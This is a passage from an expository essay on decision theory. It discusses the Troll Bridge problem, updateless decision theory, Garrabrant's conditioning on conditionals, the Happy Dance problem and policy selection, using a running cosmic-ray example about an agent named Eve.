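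CDT has a better reply. The agent sells the contract back because she treats the bill she ends up with as fully under her control. If she intervenes on her decision instead, then even after deciding on the $100 she has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up with the $1, because a ray may reverse her decision. The contract pays $1,000 in that case, so it is still worth a tenth of a cent, and she will not sell it for half of that. The Dutch book works here only against the version of CDT that ignores interference between decision and action.

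That reply does not protect CDT in general. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a scenario in which a CDT agent makes a single choice that loses money in expectation, and extends it to a Dutch book over time.

Demski claims that conditional and causal expectations should agree wherever an action has a real chance of happening, but he does not conclude that EDT is right. With 1 per cent exploration, Eve's expectations nearly agree, since her conditional value for the $100 becomes $99.90 and its causal value is just under $100.

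### Troll Bridge

If the expectations should agree, the simplest policy would be to use conditional expectations and explore enough to keep them sensible. This policy fails in a problem that *Troll Bridge* presents and credits to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being blown up on the bridge is worth −10. The agent takes the action with the higher expected utility, except that it follows the chicken rule and takes any action to which it assigns probability zero. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent could cross for that reason only if its logic were inconsistent, so a consistent agent that crossed would be safe.

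The agent gives probability 1 to whatever its logic proves, and it can reason as follows.

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing pays −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Either crossing had the higher expected utility, or the chicken rule made the agent cross.
3. Given the proof, the expected utility of crossing was −10, so the chicken rule must have been responsible.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay −10.
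5. So if there is a proof that crossing pays −10, it is true that crossing pays −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The agent finds the proof and does not cross. It would refuse even if the explosion reduced its payoff by only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain of the explosion and is not weighing its probability.

Random exploration does not solve the problem. The troll can treat a random crossing as dumb too, and a similar proof still works. A logical inductor agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each ordinary crossing, then discover the proof and stop.

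As in the cosmic ray problem, the bridge agent rejects the better action because taking it would show that something had gone wrong inside it. But Eve's mistake depends on her initial beliefs, and she avoids it if she starts out expecting to take the $100, whereas the bridge agent reaches its conclusion whatever it believed at the start. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains a similar example without the troll, in which an action is worth 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not.

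One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply conceded that the reasoning is not obviously pathological but compared it to chess. A player cannot call a move insane before working out its consequences. If she assumes that only an insane player would make the move, she may avoid it "only because it looks insane", and it may look insane only because she avoids it. The comparison fits Eve at least as well as it fits the bridge agent.

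By 2021 Demski thought he had a solution. He argued that counterfactual expectations should match conditional ones in the real world, but that the agent should not calculate them from the conditional ones. Suppose an agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing is 10. Under the supposition that there is a proof that crossing has a value of −10, its conditional expectation drops, but its counterfactual expectation need not. The agent could then cross because crossing looked good, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. Step 3 therefore fails, and the proof does not go through. Without the proof, the conditional expectation can also remain at 10, matching the counterfactual one.

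Demski had not worked out what would keep them in agreement. One option was to find further axioms for counterfactuals, strict enough to make them follow experience but loose enough to block the proof. Another was to base counterfactuals on conditional bets, which the market refunds if the agent does not take the action. The prices of these bets need not change in response to a proof that the action leads to disaster. This approach would mean abandoning the usual formula for conditional probability, and he thought the agent would probably still need the chicken rule. He described the problem of counterfactuals as mostly settled, but later agreed that he should have put this more modestly, since the mathematics was unfinished.

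He had also become less willing to rely on forced exploration. He preferred agents that experiment only when they expect the information to justify the experiment, so that they can choose not to press a dangerous button. This would not help an EDT agent who is certain that she is disposed to take the $1. When she considers taking the $100 as an experiment, she conditions on taking it and still concludes that a ray has struck.

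## Updateless choice: conditioning on a policy instead of an act

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An agent that follows UDT does whatever its earlier self, before making any observations, would have committed it to do. This might help Eve, because her trouble comes from a belief about her own disposition that an earlier self might not yet have.

### The High/Low card game

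Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the theory with a game that Alice and Bob play once. Alice draws a card, which is High or Low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if it is Low and (1−p)² dollars if it is High, so he does best by stating the probability he actually assigns. He cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she plays.

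Suppose Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows Low cards, then whenever she shows nothing, Bob will know that she has a High card.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a Low card | Loss with a High card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a Low card | 0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Never show a card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Before the draw, Alice would want to commit to never showing a card. Under UDT, she sticks to that policy after she sees the Low card, even though showing it would now save her 25 cents.

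Some philosophers conclude that UDT and EDT answer different questions, one about the best policy and the other about the best action. In his 2026 essay *Coherent Care*, Demski rejects this compromise. He thinks of an agent as a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice for one decision should not undermine the others.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent loses nothing by choosing policies, because one available policy is to respond to each observation as an ordinary agent would. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes explicit that the agent must also stop updating on what it sees. If Alice chose a policy after updating on her Low card, she would ignore the High card and choose to show. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent that conditions on its whole policy but still treats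 its history as evidence.

Dai's first version of UDT chose the response to each observation separately. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives an example where this fails. An agent presses a red or a green button, then has its memory of the press erased and chooses again. It knows which round it is in. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red in the other round, red looks better in this one, so it can end up with $5. Dai's revised version chooses both responses together and gets the $10. The first version can fail without updating on anything, because the agent's prior may already predict that it will press red.

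### Conditioning on "I take a, given that I observe o"

An EDT agent updates on its observation o and then conditions on an action a. An updateless agent has to suppose that it takes a if it observes o, while remaining unsure whether it will observe o. Garrabrant (2017) asked in *Conditioning on Conditionals* how the agent's probabilities should change under this supposition, since the supposition is not an ordinary event.

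His answer was to look for a new distribution Q that satisfies the supposition and differs as little as possible from the prior P. He measured the difference by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i)/Q(i)].

The first distribution supplies the weights for the average, so D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ. D(P‖Q) is also infinite if Q rules out something that P allows, so a definition that uses D(P‖Q) has to approach the supposition as a limit. Garrabrant considered three definitions.

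1. Q minimises D(Q‖P), subject to Q(a|o) = 1.
2. Q minimises D(P‖Q), subject to Q(a|o) = x, as x approaches 1.
3. Q minimises D(P‖Q), subject to Q(o and not a) = x, as x approaches 0.

All three reduce to ordinary conditioning when the supposition is an ordinary event. An example with two observations and two actions shows how they differ. All four combinations are equally likely, and the supposition is that the agent takes a₁ if it observes o₁.

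| | Prior | Definitions 1 and 3 | Definition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₁ and a₁ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| o₁ and a₂ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| o₂ and a₁ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| o₂ and a₂ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Total for o₁ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Definitions 1 and 3 delete the combination that breaks the rule and share its probability among the other three. The chance of observing o₁ therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, as if deciding how to respond to o₁ made o₁ less likely. Definition 2 resets the agent's response to o₁ and leaves the chance of o₁ unchanged. Garrabrant preferred definition 2. He thought definition 1 minimised the divergence in the wrong direction, and he read definition 3 as conditioning on the "if … then" of formal logic.

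He also objected that resetting never lets the agent believe that its policy affects what it observes. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the small one. An agent with that policy is more likely to see a full box, but an agent that resets can't believe this. Garrabrant suggested applying the supposition both to the real agent and to the copy in the predictor's head, so that the copy's choice could change what the real agent sees. He found this unsatisfying because the agent would need to know in advance where all its copies are.

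In a later proposal, an agent that sees a full box considers that it may be a copy inside the predictor's simulation, where its choice determines whether the real box gets filled. With a suitable rule for dividing probability between original and copy, agents that update on their observations can often make the same choices as UDT, though they coordinate less well across different observations. This proposal does not help Eve, because nobody is simulating her.

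### The Happy Dance problem

*The Happy Dance Problem*, a post by Demski based mainly on Garrabrant's ideas, shows how deletion can lead to a bad choice. An agent has an even chance of receiving a pile of money. If the money comes, the agent can do a happy dance, but the embarrassment would reduce the value of the outcome from $1,000 to $900. The agent expects to dance, so it gives probability 0.5 to no money, 0.4 to money and a dance, and 0.1 to money and no dance.

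Supposing "if the money comes, I dance" rules out the case where the money comes and the agent doesn't dance, which had probability 0.1. The chance of money becomes 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and the policy appears to be worth $400. Supposing "if the money comes, I don't dance" rules out the case where the money comes and the agent dances, which had probability 0.4. The chance of money falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, and the policy appears to be worth about $167. The agent therefore chooses to dance, because refusing seems to make the money less likely. In fact the chance of money is one half either way, so refusing is worth $500 and dancing is worth $450.

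Resetting gives these correct figures, but it still fails in transparent Newcomb. Demski concluded that probabilities for observations and actions don't contain enough information to tell the two problems apart. In one, dancing is correlated with money only by an accident of the prior, and in the other, a predictor creates the correlation.

Demski's solution was to condition on a policy, meaning a fact about what the agent's code would do on each possible input. "The code dances if it is shown the money" is then true or false even in worlds where no money comes. In the Happy Dance problem, this fact is unrelated to whether the money comes, so conditioning on it leaves the chance of money at one half. In transparent Newcomb, the predictor has examined the code, so conditioning on the policy changes the chance of a full box, as it should. Demski acknowledged that he could not say where the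 agent's beliefs about such connections between its policy and the world would come from. Dai commented that he had always meant UDT to condition on logical statements about the code's output, and that a good theory of logical uncertainty might supply the connections.

Another commenter objected that a competent updateless agent would never expect itself to dance. Demski replied in the comments on *The Happy Dance Problem* by making the example more extreme. If the prior makes it almost certain that the agent will dance, deletion makes refusing seem to guarantee that no money comes. With a one-in-a-million chance of money and no dance, refusing seems to be worth a fifth of a cent and dancing about $450. An agent equally sure it would refuse would find refusing better, so both expectations are self-confirming, like Eve's.

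The obvious fix is to pick the self-confirming expectation that yields the highest utility. Demski noted that this introduces a new kind of counterfactual, about which expectation the agent ends up with, and may give wrong answers when a predictor models the agent in some other way.

### Eve's choice from an earlier standpoint

Neither post applies these methods to the cosmic ray problem, but we can infer what they would imply. Suppose that Eve, before observing anything, assigns a probability of 1/2 to finding the two bills, and that she gets nothing if they are not there. Let r be one in a million, and let q be her prior credence that she is disposed to take the $100 if she finds the bills.

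Resetting changes how likely she is to end up with the $100, but not the fraction of those cases that a ray causes. She therefore needs q to be above about 9.1r, as under EDT.

Deletion makes the problem worse. When q is small, supposing that she takes the $100 removes nearly all the worlds in which she finds the bills. Even without cosmic rays, the policy of taking the $100 is worth 100q/(1+q) and the policy of taking the $1 is worth (1−q)/(2−q). The $100 policy is worth more only if q is above about 0.005. If q is 0.001, which is more than EDT needs, she values the $100 policy at about 10 cents and the $1 policy at about 50 cents.

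Conditioning on her code's output works best, provided a ray can interfere only after the code has run. The output then gives no evidence about rays, and she makes the same choice as an FDT agent for any q above zero.

| Prior credence q | Resetting | Deletion | Conditioning on the code's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.001 | $100 | $1 | $100 |
| 0.000001 | $1 | $1 | $100 |
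| 0 | $1 | $1 | undefined |

The last column changes if a ray can rewrite the code, as damage to an agent's circuits might. "My code outputs 'take the $100'" could then be true because of damage. If Eve was already almost certain of her policy, she would again blame a ray, so the problem can return. An earlier self who has no idea what she will choose takes the $100 under every method.

UDT can therefore set Eve's confidence aside if it came from evidence her earlier self had not seen, such as an informant's report or records of her past choices. It cannot do so if the confidence was in her prior from the start, because her earlier self would have had it too.

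### Supposing that one's code is different

The bottom row of the table is the natural case for a program that knows its own source code. In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor considers a robot that learns its source code is A, where A outputs action X. To imagine taking action Y, the robot seems to need a world in which A outputs Y, which contradicts the fact that A outputs X.

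One of Taylor's alternatives is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. The agent instead reasons with "if … then" statements while it is still unsure of its choice. Taylor notes that spurious counterfactuals return if the agent becomes sure of its action too early.

She preferred instead to let the source code depend on the policy. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code, B, and would never have seen that its code was A. This supposition involves no contradiction, and it leads naturally to UDT because it concerns the whole policy. For Eve, taking the $100 could then mean that her programmers had written different code, with no cosmic ray involved.

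A commenter objected that such a world might differ from ours in ways that should not affect the choice. Suppose an agent has learned over a lifetime that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. If programmers built an agent that goes right despite this, their world might be one where such choices are rare and going right usually yields 100. The agent would then go right for no good reason. Taylor replied that it is stranger still to imagine a pure maximiser's code choosing the worse path, but she expected her approach to have much in common with EDT. The objection resembles the cosmic ray problem, with unusual programmers in place of the ray.

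### How to stay ignorant, and what it costs

Even before it observes anything, an ideal Bayesian agent has logical knowledge, including knowledge of its own output. Demski and colleagues state that the agent must not already know the details of its own policy if "I do a" is to be a meaningful supposition.

A real agent doesn't know its output until it has done the computation, so it could choose a policy before then. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes a way to do this with a logical inductor. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the resulting rough beliefs to choose a policy for acting on the better beliefs it will have later. Combined with exploration over policies, this solves the five-and-ten problem and Agent Simulates Predictor, though not Troll Bridge. The post nonetheless calls the method "a dirty trick", because it offers no principle for deciding when to choose.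 The agent has to choose before it learns what it needs to ignore, but after its beliefs have stopped being chaotic. For example, if Eve chooses before she has worked out her own disposition, she may also have absurd beliefs about hospital bills.

According to Demski and colleagues, the early beliefs of a logical inductor can be almost anything, so a commitment based on them is close to arbitrary. They want an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that helps, which would limit the harm from a poor prior. They have not yet found conditions that guarantee this behavior.

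*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* explains why the difficulty is specific to logic. The earlier self can leave its later selves a simple table of responses if they only gain observations, but if they also learn more mathematics, the earlier self has to hand control to a more capable reasoner that it does not understand. Demski and Garrabrant point out that even for ordinary observations, UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

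An updateless agent can also remain stuck with a bad starting belief. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto suggests that such agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly for this reason. Demski accepts in *Coherent Care* that having to supply a prior is a real drawback of UDT, and that an unlucky prior can lead a learning agent to avoid a good action, as in the logical inductor example. The designer can then make the agent explore, look for another remedy, or accept the lost opportunities because the method works well elsewhere.
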